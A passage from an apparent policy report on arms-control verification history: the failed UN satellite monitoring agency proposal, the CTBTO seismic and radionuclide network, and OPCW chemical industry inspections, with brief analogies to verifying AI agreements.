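| Stage 3: one close-look satellite, with development and ground facilities, over ten years | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |

The last column shows what governments would have paid, in today's money. It does not estimate what the same system would cost to build now, because satellite prices have not moved in line with consumer prices.

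The experts claimed that even the most complete version would cost "well under 1 per cent of the total annual expenditure on armaments" each year (quoted in Ushioda). *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (Dorn, 1986) applies this claim to a four-satellite programme, which would be consistent with three ordinary satellites and one close-look satellite. On that reading, the items in the table, excluding yearly running costs, total about $2.6 billion.

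Spread over ten years, this comes to $260 million a year. If each station cost $2 million a year to operate, running the centre and ten stations would add about $50 million, bringing the total to roughly $310 million a year. Dorn quotes an estimate that world military spending was more than $1.6 trillion between the UN's special sessions of 1978 and 1982, or about $400 billion a year. The agency would have cost less than 0.1 per cent of that.

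This calculation probably leaves out some large expenses, such as operating and replacing the satellites. But the experts' claim was still correct, because the true cost could have been ten times as high and remained below 1 per cent of arms spending.

It was also an easy test to pass. Defence ministries were not going to pay for ISMA out of their weapons budgets, and an international organisation has to raise its money from members who may pay late or not at all. In today's money, $310 million a year is more than $1.2 billion, several times the IAEA's regular verification budget for 2026. Pugwash scientists who assessed the plan in Avignon thought such a system would eventually be necessary but did not expect it soon, partly because of the "great cost" (Pugwash, 1980).

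The first stage would have been much cheaper. Even in today's money, running the processing centre would have cost less than the IAEA now spends on verification. But the centre would have needed high-quality images from the United States and the Soviet Union, and it could have used the experts' budget to buy them only if both governments were willing to sell.

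## Why the satellite agency was never created, and who took over its work

The UN General Assembly voted on the French plan three times, and the plan's supporters won easily each time. In December 1978, 121 countries voted for a preliminary study and none voted against. The 18 abstentions came from the Soviet bloc and one Western country, the United States. A year later no country opposed a fuller study and only 11 abstained, again including both superpowers. In December 1982 the Assembly voted 126 to nine, with 11 abstentions, for France's request that the Secretary-General report on practical arrangements for the agency. The United States abstained again, but the Soviet Union voted against.

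None of these resolutions committed a government to anything beyond further study. In October 1983 the Secretary-General replied that the Assembly "would have to decide upon a process and a legal framework". In practice, that required governments to negotiate a treaty, but none called a conference to do so. In 1982 the plan had been on the provisional agenda of a special session on disarmament, but delegates never formally discussed it. According to Dorn, the superpowers apparently blocked attempts to raise it at a UN conference on space that August.

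Support for the agency was weaker than the votes suggest. When the United Nations asked governments for their views in 1979, only 38 replied, about a quarter of the members. Of these, only the United States and Cuba opposed the agency. Dorn counts 21 replies as support without reservations, which is generous, because Kuwait withheld its final view until it had seen the experts' study, and Denmark and Greece welcomed only the study. No government promised money or a satellite. Romania suggested that the most heavily armed countries lend their satellites free of charge. Japan thought it essential that countries able to launch satellites agree, which left the decision largely to the two governments least likely to do so.

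### The American objections

The United States told the UN that the agency would be "neither feasible nor desirable in the foreseeable future". It argued, among other things, that governments would not let the agency's staff choose what to photograph. If members had to agree unanimously on the choice, it said, they would soon reach deadlock, and if they voted, many would reject the result because it concerned national security.

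This was a real difficulty, but the Americans overstated it by calling it "probably insoluble". The IAEA's Board has made decisions by divided votes, as it did on Syria in 2011. However, it has often been slow, and an agency meant for crises would have had less time to decide.

The Americans also warned that the agency's conclusions might differ from those of governments with their own satellites, and that such disputes would weaken public trust in arms control. France had partly avoided this problem by leaving judgements about compliance to another body. Disagreement can also be useful. Austria argued in 1979 that an independent reading of the evidence might stop a government from starting a war by mistake. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, showed the Security Council satellite images as evidence that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons. Hans Blix, who by then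 led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, replied that the movements at one site could just as easily have been routine. After the invasion, American searchers found no chemical weapons stockpiles.

Control of the data divided even the plan's supporters. Any UN member could have joined ISMA, so governments outside a treaty might have seen sensitive evidence about those inside it. The United States thought members would struggle to agree on restrictions and probably could not enforce them. Romania wanted the results to go to every state and to the public, while Spain wanted to stop members from using them to threaten another country. It would have been hard to satisfy both. *Confidence Building Measures Using Space Resources* (Doyle 1998), a review by a space lawyer, considers confidential handling practical, and the IAEA keeps inspection details confidential. But confidentiality would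 have disappointed the governments that wanted ISMA to end a monopoly on information.

The Americans had a stronger case on interpretation. Analysts need long experience, and often other information that ISMA would not have had, such as reports from an intelligence service's informants. In Iraq in 1991, for example, satellite pictures were much more useful alongside a defector's account. Training could have helped with experience. According to *European Satellite Surveillance Urged by France's CNES Head* (1981), Hubert Curien, who led the French space agency, suggested that analysts practise on test zones where colleagues on the ground could check what the images showed.

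The United States guessed that the agency might cost as much as the entire UN, whose regular budget was then roughly $500 million a year. Going by the experts' later estimates, this was plausible for an agency with its own satellites but far too high for the first stage, the processing centre.

The United States had a different objection to this cheaper version. It did not expect any government to supply data that might reveal its satellites' abilities and help others evade detection. This was partly a prediction of its own refusal, since the United States was one of the two main potential suppliers. An AI agency that relied on leading companies or their governments for evidence could meet the same refusal.

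Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA when France made its proposal, wrote in 1985 that the American position had been mistaken. He said Washington had wanted "exclusive control over the data we could gather and France and others could not". By 1985 France, India, Japan and a group of European countries had satellite programmes under way, and Turner thought the United States could safely share much of its older technology. He proposed an Open Skies Agency that would distribute American satellite data. The United States could withhold some data to protect a source, but the agency would regularly receive certain information regardless of whose actions it revealed.

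This is one former official's view, and there were legitimate reasons to hide what a satellite could see. But Turner took Soviet power seriously. The Space Review's *Spooks and satellites* reports that in 1978 he declared that the "Russians can kill us in space". His account also fits the American reply, in which the United States rejected the expensive version because of its cost and the cheap one because it would mean sharing data.

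### Soviet and Dutch doubts

The Soviet Union did not reply in 1979. In 1982 it explained its vote by saying that the agency would monitor countries without any link to actual disarmament, and that the agency's legal nature was still in question. Cuba had made the first of these complaints in 1979, and Dorn says it was probably reflecting the Soviet view.

The complaint was wrong about treaties, because the parties to each one would have decided together how to use the agency, but right about crises, when ISMA could have photographed troops that no treaty limited. *Satellite and Airborne Surveillance*, from a 1987 workshop, lists a related fear among some people outside the Soviet bloc that governments were using verification as a "smoke screen" to slow disarmament. The United States also came close to the Soviet position in its reply, arguing that monitoring should be tailored to specific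 agreements and done by the parties themselves.

The legal argument is harder to take at face value. In the early 1960s Soviet diplomats called American spy satellites illegal and threatened a UN resolution condemning them. Then the Soviet Union developed its own, and in July 1963 Khrushchev offered to show satellite photographs to the Belgian foreign minister. By September a Soviet delegate had dropped the usual objections.

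The Netherlands had welcomed the French plan in 1979. In 1982 it still called the idea "praiseworthy" but expected serious political and practical problems in the short term. It doubted that every country would accept the "intrusive and indiscriminate collection of information". As Canada had pointed out, satellites collect more than is needed to verify a treaty. A camera passing over a missile silo may also photograph a port and a barracks. But the superpowers were already taking such pictures of everyone. ISMA would mainly have changed who saw them, and a country with hostile neighbours might reasonably object to that.

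### Canadian and Soviet alternatives

The United States had also warned that ISMA might buy satellites before anyone knew which treaties they would have to monitor. In the mid-1980s Canada tried the opposite approach with PAXSAT, two studies of satellites designed for particular treaties. External Affairs Canada's brochure *PAXSAT concept* (1987) described the idea. An international group would operate the satellites. According to Peace Magazine, PAXSAT A would look for weapons in space and PAXSAT B would monitor armies in Europe.

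PAXSAT A would fly close to a suspicious satellite and examine it. Satellites are expensive to launch, so engineers usually build them to fit their task exactly. Analysts can therefore infer a lot about a satellite's purpose from its shape, antennas and orbit. PAXSAT A could also measure how much fuel the other satellite burned to change its orbit and how fast it accelerated. Analysts could use these measurements to estimate the target's weight and density, which would give clues to what was inside. Reaching a target might take up to 90 days, and about two-thirds of PAXSAT A's weight would be fuel.

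The engineers considered a mix of radar, optical and infrared sensors for PAXSAT B. Two radar satellites could image chosen sites in Europe every day and a half, even through cloud, and cover the whole continent in a week. Two satellites with optical and infrared sensors in lower orbits would need about three months to cover the continent. The engineers concluded that countries other than the superpowers had the technology to build the system by the mid to late 1990s.

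Neither satellite flew. PAXSAT A needed a treaty banning weapons in space, but the United States opposed giving a committee in Geneva the authority to negotiate one, and the committee last met in 1994, according to NTI's *PAROS Treaty*. European governments agreed to limit their conventional forces in 1990, but they relied on inspectors and national satellites to check compliance. Canada had shown how to design a satellite to verify a particular treaty, but such a design was of little use until governments agreed on the treaty.

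Soviet policy changed sharply after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. That year the government proposed a World Space Organisation, which would have promoted peaceful cooperation and helped monitor agreements against an arms race in space. Kokeyev and Androsov, in *Verification the Soviet Stance Its Past Present and Future*, describe the change in policy from inside the Soviet foreign ministry and end with a later Soviet proposal for an international verification agency.

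A later Soviet proposal was much more intrusive than ISMA. Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Propose International Panel for On-Site Inspections of All Space Launches* reports that the chief Soviet delegate in Geneva wanted an international committee to inspect every object countries planned to put into space. The Soviet Union submitted a fuller plan in March 1988, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Establishment of an international system of verification of the non-deployment of weapons* (1988). Permanent inspection teams near launch sites would examine each payload before launch, and the launching country would have to show that the payload was not a weapon and did not carry one.

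Western delegates saw the Soviet proposal for an inspectorate as aimed largely at the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence plan. They were probably right, but inspecting payloads could still have been a good way to check a ban on weapons in space. The United States replied that existing treaties made the inspectorate unnecessary. Doyle calls this "untenable", because those treaties did not cover every country or every weapon. In 1946, the United States had wanted international inspectors and the Soviet Union had refused them.

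### A satellite centre for Europe

In 1989 France revived the cheapest part of its original plan, a satellite image processing agency that would use pictures from existing satellites and share information with its members. The proposal won little support in the Conference on Disarmament. Two years later, France and its allies in the Western European Union, a defence group of nine countries, decided to create something similar for themselves.

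Their centre opened in 1993 at Torrejón in Spain (Hashimoto, 1994, *Verification Systems from Outer Space*). It first used pictures from civilian satellites and planned to add some from Helios 1, a military satellite that France, Italy and Spain would share. The European Union took over the centre in 2002 and now calls it the EU Satellite Centre.

The founders set aside about $43 million to set up the European centre and run it for three years with some 30 staff. ISMA's experts had expected their processing centre to cost $83–98 million over a similar period (roughly $140–160 million in 1991 dollars), not counting the images. The European centre was probably smaller than the one they had in mind, but it shows that a useful start was possible for less than a third of their estimate.

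Doyle thinks ISMA most likely failed because of its cost. Cost could plausibly have ruled out the satellites, but wealthy governments could easily have afforded the first stage. Hashimoto blames the refusal of the two countries that had the technology. That explanation is more convincing for 1978 but less so for 1989, when France's cheaper proposal failed even though anyone could buy French satellite images.

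Political trust probably explains much of the difference. The members of the Western European Union were allies and did not expect to use the pictures against one another. The Netherlands, for example, had doubted that all countries would accept ISMA, but within a few years its government was considering a European satellite agency. The European agreement was easier to reach, but it gives countries outside the EU no right to order an investigation from the centre.

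Former Cold War opponents did agree to share pictures taken from aircraft. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which revived an idea of Eisenhower's, lets each member fly over another's entire territory with at least 72 hours' notice, and other members can obtain copies of the images. But the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, so it no longer covers the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals.

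### Pictures for sale

Curien said in 1981 that the superpowers were no longer the only countries capable of high-quality surveillance from space. Five years later France, working with Sweden and Belgium, launched the first SPOT satellite and sold its pictures commercially. Dorn suggests France went ahead because support for ISMA was growing slowly. This can't be the whole explanation, since France was already planning SPOT when it proposed the agency.

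SPOT's first images had a resolution of 10 metres, much coarser than American military images. They still made news and increased pressure for Soviet openness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Satellites Look Down on Us*. Florini (1988) observed in *The opening skies* that the superpowers had long accepted each other's spying, but that other countries' satellites posed a new challenge to American security. By 1994 President Clinton had decided to let some American companies sell high-resolution images, and several were preparing satellites that could show details about 1 metre across.

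Hashimoto reproduces figures from ISMA's experts on how sharp a picture has to be. The table below gives the coarsest resolution that would work for some of the objects they listed.

| Object | To detect it | To recognise its general type | To identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6 m | 4.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Aircraft | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.9 m |
| Missile site | 3 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m |
| Vehicle | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
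| Artillery or rockets | 0.9 m | 0.6 m | 0.15 m |

The first SPOT pictures were too coarse to detect anything in this table. At 1 metre, an analyst could detect everything except artillery and rockets. Companies now sell images at about 30 cm, sharper than the half-metre the experts wanted for ISMA's close-look satellites. At that resolution, an analyst could identify everything in the table except artillery and rockets. Analysts also use commercial images to find large data centres. Governments can still limit this trade because they license the companies that operate the satellites.

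The IAEA has gained a great deal from commercial satellite imagery. In 1993 it depended on American photographs of North Korea. It no longer has to, and in 2026 it could follow traffic at Isfahan on images it had bought itself. James Keeley found no absolute legal bar to an international organisation buying and using such images, and gave the IAEA as an example.

In 2025 the IAEA bought an average of about 15 satellite images for each country under safeguards. But it looks for nuclear activity, and governments can't ask it to investigate troops gathering at a border.

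### What nobody does for all states

Other organisations now do much of what France wanted ISMA to do, but they serve narrower groups or purposes.

| ISMA's planned work | Who does similar work now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to check arms agreements | Governments with satellites, and the IAEA for nuclear safeguards | A service for the parties to any arms treaty |
| Investigating a crisis | National intelligence services, the EU Satellite Centre and private analysts | An investigation that any government can request |
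| Keeping pictures for later comparison | Governments and satellite companies | An international archive for security work |
| Operating satellites | Governments and companies | Satellites under the control of an international security agency |
| Reporting the facts to a political body | The IAEA, on nuclear matters | A neutral account of military activity, open to all states |

The UN's satellite centre in Geneva, UNOSAT, comes closest to filling the last gap. It analyses images of natural disasters and war damage and publishes many of its findings. But it has no general mandate to check compliance with arms treaties or to investigate one government's military complaint against another.

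A government without satellites can now buy satellite images of a neighbour's air base, but it still needs someone to interpret them. The neighbour can dismiss the interpretation as biased, whether it comes from the government's own analysts, an ally or a private group. A neutral agency would give other governments an account from outside the dispute, though it would not end such arguments, as Iran's disputes with the IAEA show.

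Since 1986 a group of countries could have set up ISMA's first stage using commercial satellite pictures, without help from Washington or Moscow. The Europeans did this for themselves, but nobody has done it for all UN members. The Dutch objection of 1982 may be the best explanation. Many governments do not want an international body studying their military sites, even though their rivals can buy pictures of the same places.

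## Nuclear test monitoring: a shared sensor network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes. The treaty has never entered into force, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a working sensor network to detect explosions and shares its findings with every country that has signed. Governments that would not share satellite pictures with a UN agency constantly send the CTBTO data from sensors on their own soil. No other body that governments have built more closely resembles ISMA.

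### Four kinds of sensor

When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. CTBTO reports on the website of Kazakhstan's data centre that 307 of these 337 facilities are certified.

| Technology | Planned stations | What the stations pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground |
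| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive dust and, at 40 stations, radioactive gas |

Only the radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The rock around an underground test traps most of the radioactive dust, but xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, can seep out through cracks. The most useful form of xenon loses half its radioactivity every five days, so it has to reach a station within a few weeks to be detected.

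Engineers from the host country usually operate the stations, which could make other governments distrust the data. So before the CTBTO certifies a station, it checks that the data are authenticated, that nobody can tamper with them and that they reach Vienna without interruption.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

When something shakes the ground in western China, a pressure wave travels through the rock at about 8 km a second, reaching a station 720 km away in about 90 seconds. Computers at the International Data Centre in Vienna compare arrival times at different stations to work out where and when the wave started. They produce a first list of events within a couple of hours and improve it with data from the auxiliary stations. Analysts then discard false events, correct the others and issue a reviewed bulletin, usually within about ten days. The bulletin normally includes a seismic event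 only if three or more primary stations recorded clear signals.

The centre also marks events that are almost certainly natural. Nobody can put a bomb 50 km underground, so a tremor from that depth must be an earthquake. For shallower events, analysts compare types of wave. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault and usually makes stronger surface waves. If a station detects xenon, meteorologists can run a weather model backwards to see where the gas might have come from.

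All 188 signatories can get the raw recordings as well as the bulletins, even if they have not ratified the treaty. Governments with their own seismologists can check the centre's work, and others can rely on the bulletins. By contrast, France had planned to withhold ISMA's raw data from the agency's members.

### Why governments keep the verdict

The centre can report a shallow tremor of a certain size with the features of an explosion, but the treaty leaves the final judgement on whether it was a nuclear test to member governments. The blog post *The power of verification* (2025) stresses that they all make this judgement from the same data.

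A finding that a country had tested a bomb could lead to sanctions, or to other countries testing their own. Governments with large intelligence services were unlikely to let an international staff decide for them whether a test had taken place. Leaving that judgment to governments also protects the staff, who would otherwise have to accuse a government that hosts their stations and helps pay their salaries.

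In practice the organisation's leaders do offer opinions, though it is easier for them to clear a country than to accuse one. In September 2017, about three weeks after North Korea's largest test, China's earthquake agency detected what it called a "suspected explosion" there. The head of the CTBTO, Lassina Zerbo, wrote on Twitter that the event was "unlikely Man-made", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'*. His successor, Robert Floyd, has rejected claims on social media that two tremors in Iran in late 2024 were secret tests, Rudaw reports.

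### Scientists prepare the system

Experts from East and West had discussed such a network in Geneva in 1958. The British delegation suggested 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors (Console, *The GSE Story*, 2025). Governments could not agree on how to check for underground tests, particularly how many inspections to allow. In 1963 they banned tests in the air, in space and underwater. The nuclear powers continued testing underground (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

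In July 1976 Sweden proposed a group of experts to study how countries could work together to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1976). The committee set up the group that month. Its members, mostly seismologists, came from both sides of the Cold War. It became known as the Group of Scientific Experts and met for 20 years.

The group's job was to work out how countries could exchange and process seismic data, and it did not have to settle whether anyone should stop testing. This let it continue while political talks were stuck. It also ran three worldwide trials:

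1. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged short descriptions of the signals their stations recorded.
2. In 1991, participants sent full recordings to four data centres, including one in Moscow and one in Washington.
3. In 1995, stations began sending data to a single prototype centre near Washington.

*GSETT 3* (1994), written before the third trial, describes the trial as an "operationally realistic test". *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) drew lessons from the results while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. When work on the permanent network started in 1997, its engineers already had methods and software that had been tested. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) similarly proposes that a US project develop verification technology for AI before any agreement exists.

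### Two explosions in 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT, but the United States did not trust its own estimates of how large Soviet tests were.

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its magnitude. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan, a common formula is

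magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For the American site in Nevada, the constants are about 3.92 and 0.81, because hotter rock deep below the site absorbs more of the wave. A Soviet explosion of 113 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.0. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 360 kilotons and wrongly conclude that the Soviet Union had broken the limit. American analysts knew about this effect but disagreed about how much to correct for it.

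The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which *Test ban compliance* describes as the alternative to distant seismic measurements. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and instruments record how quickly the spreading shock wave crushes and shortens it. A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster. The method requires foreign technicians to work right beside a nuclear test.

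In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva and planned a way to compare methods of measuring the yield of nuclear tests, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode a bomb at its own site while both measured the yield. By June 1988 the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site, and Soviet scientists in Nevada had attended several ordinary American tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. The Nevada explosion was on 17 August and the Soviet one on 14 September.

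The White House said the experiment had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). But Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, came close to the on-site measurements using only seismic waves recorded by distant sensors, estimating the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December.

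The experiment settled an argument about measuring large, announced explosions at known sites, but it could not show whether anyone would detect a small, secret one.

### The record on North Korea

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The yields below are approximate ranges from governments and independent seismologists, because the CTBTO does not publish yield estimates.

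| Date | Approximate magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Less than 1 |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 2–5 |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 6–16 |
| January 2016 | 4.9 | 7–16 |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 10–25 |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 70–280 |

The ranges are wide because nobody outside North Korea knows exactly how deep the bombs were or how the surrounding rock affected the waves. The Semipalatinsk formula gives about 4 kilotons for a magnitude of 4.9, and the Nevada formula gives 16.

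The designers wanted the network to detect a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world. It detected North Korea's 2006 test, which was probably smaller, with little more than half of its stations working. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon consistent with a release from North Korea. The 2009 test was larger, but no station detected any gas from it. After the 2013 test, xenon did not reach a station in Japan for 55 days, and it may have escaped when someone opened a tunnel at the test site.

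This is strong evidence that the network can detect explosions of a kiloton or so, but North Korea was a fairly easy case. It used one known site and announced every test, so nobody had to depend on xenon for proof. Floyd goes too far when he says, in WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), that any country developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it and that everyone would know. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design, and South Africa built several bombs without a known test.

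### Nine missing ratifications

The Geneva negotiations required consensus, and India blocked it in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority on 10 September. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. These are the countries that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

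The treaty cannot take effect until all 44 countries on a fixed list ratify it. The list was meant to stop any country capable of building a bomb from staying outside while the others gave up testing, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. So far 35 have ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The remaining country, Russia, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests.

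The NPT needed ratification only by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries. A similar rule could have brought the test ban into force for most of the world years ago. The organisation would then have had the right to inspect its members, though the treaty would not have bound the countries most likely to test.

On-site inspection is the most important power the CTBTO lacks. Once the treaty is in force, a member could ask for an inspection of the site of a suspicious event, and 30 of the 51 governments on an executive council would have to approve it. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, small aftershocks and signs of drilling, under managed access. For now the council does not exist and the inspectors can only practise. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including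 Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in autumn 2026.

### The disputed event of June 2020

The treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, but the network can reliably identify only those equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd expects the threshold to fall but told Kommersant that the sensors would never detect explosions with yields close to zero. Governments are supposed to deal with smaller explosions through consultation and inspection.

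In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 from 720 km away. The station belongs to the CTBTO's network. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded".

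Floyd replied that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tonnes. He said in a statement reported in Swissinfo's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China* that nobody could be sure of the cause from these data alone. He added that the treaty's tools for such disputes could be used only once it was in force.

Yeaw also claimed that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. This worked in 1966, when American engineers set off a bomb with a yield of 380 tonnes in a cavity in Mississippi salt and its seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. Applied crudely, the Semipalatinsk formula equates magnitude 2.75 with an explosion of around 5 tonnes in solid rock. A well-muffled explosion of a few hundred tonnes might produce much the same signal, and so might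 an event that wasn't nuclear. An inspection soon afterwards might have shown which it was, but neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty that would allow one.

### The testing moratorium in 2025 and 2026

No country has announced a nuclear test since North Korea's in 2017, but the voluntary moratorium is under strain. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. As Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, it was unclear what he meant, since the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and statements from other officials didn't help. Russia said it would test only if the United States did first.

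In September 2026 the United States set off a conventional explosion underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The explosion did not break the moratorium on nuclear testing. In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said in an interview that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026).

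Floyd suggested in April that China, Russia and the United States ratify the treaty together. Their leaders met on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In August the EU warned that the network's money problems threatened its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

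### Why governments accepted this network

France also wanted ISMA to leave judgements to governments, so this can't explain why the test-ban network was built and ISMA wasn't. The main difference is probably what the sensors record. Satellites collect much more than anyone needs to check a treaty, while seismic stations mostly record earthquakes, and governments can also use their data for tsunami warnings.

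Russia's behaviour in 2019 supports this explanation. It had cooperated with the network for years, but several of its radionuclide stations stopped sending data after a deadly accident during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea. The stations are meant to detect nuclear tests, but they might also have picked up clues to what this weapon contained. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary, and the stations later resumed.

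The network also has to detect only nuclear explosions. The treaty bans peaceful ones too, so nobody has to distinguish permitted explosions from forbidden ones. Because the ban was specific, engineers knew what to detect and could work out how many stations they needed. ISMA, by contrast, would have monitored many treaties with different rules, as well as crises that no treaty covered.

The great powers had less to lose and more to gain from shared test monitoring than from ISMA. The United States and the Soviet Union already had their own seismic networks, and a shared one gave each data from stations inside the other's territory. Russia now hosts 32 of the network's 337 facilities. It completed the last of its 32 in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification of the treaty.

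The end of the Cold War must have helped as well, and two cases are too few to separate these causes. But France's cheaper satellite plan failed in 1989, when superpower relations were already improving, so better relations alone were probably not enough.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. They found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other, and they recommend a network for AI partly modelled on the CTBTO's. Detecting violations with such a network would be harder for AI. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, which the government responsible cannot prevent, but a data centre training a dangerous model may draw power much like one doing ordinary work.

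## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors, one without

Unlike the nuclear test ban, a ban on chemical or biological weapons requires someone to tell permitted uses of materials and equipment from forbidden ones. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine could grow anthrax instead.

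Governments have banned both chemical and biological weapons, but only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects about 200 industrial sites a year. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, has a support office with four full-time staff, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

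### How the OPCW checks an industry

The chemical convention defines a weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that fits that purpose. This definition covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors can't measure purpose. So negotiators also wrote three lists, called schedules, which sort chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because their equipment might be adaptable to making weapons.

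| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g in most laboratories | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2: some civilian use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3: heavy civilian use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
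| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Governments declare these plants every year and the OPCW chooses which to visit. A company with Schedule 2 chemicals gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit lasting up to four days. Plants in the last two categories get five days' notice and normally a one-day visit. Inspectors compare the company's records with the declaration, look at how the equipment fits together and may take samples to check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they don't try to account for every kilogram.

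For the last two categories combined, the convention also limits how many visits a country must accept each year:

maximum visits = 3 + 5 per cent of the country's declared plants, or 20 if that is lower

A country with 100 such plants would receive at most eight visits a year. With 1,000 plants it would receive 20, so each would be inspected once every 50 years on average. If the OPCW chose plants at random, a company secretly making nerve agent at one of them would have about an 18 per cent chance of a visit in ten years. Routine inspection is therefore a weak deterrent in a country with many plants, and the system depends heavily on governments policing their own companies.

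The OPCW has carried out more than 4,000 industry inspections since 1997. It planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, 130 of them at plants in the fourth category. It expected to return to its usual 241 in 2026.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also watched governments destroy their weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. That was 16 years after the original deadline and 11 years after the latest extension the treaty allowed, mostly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely was slow and expensive. Even so, no other treaty has eliminated an entire class of declared weapons under international inspection.

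### Why chemical companies let inspectors in

Events in the 1980s gave chemical companies reasons to support a treaty banning chemical weapons. Iraq used chemical weapons, some made with ingredients and equipment from Western firms, against Iran and its own Kurdish population. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Governments were adding export controls one by one, and companies could expect more. A treaty offered them one set of rules and a way to separate their business from poison gas.

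Industry representatives also helped write those rules. They advised the negotiators, met governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and opened plants for trial inspections. The trials showed companies what an inspector could learn from a control room or a sample, and helped them argue for thresholds and confidentiality rules they could accept. Under the resulting rules, inspections were short and most plants were rarely inspected.

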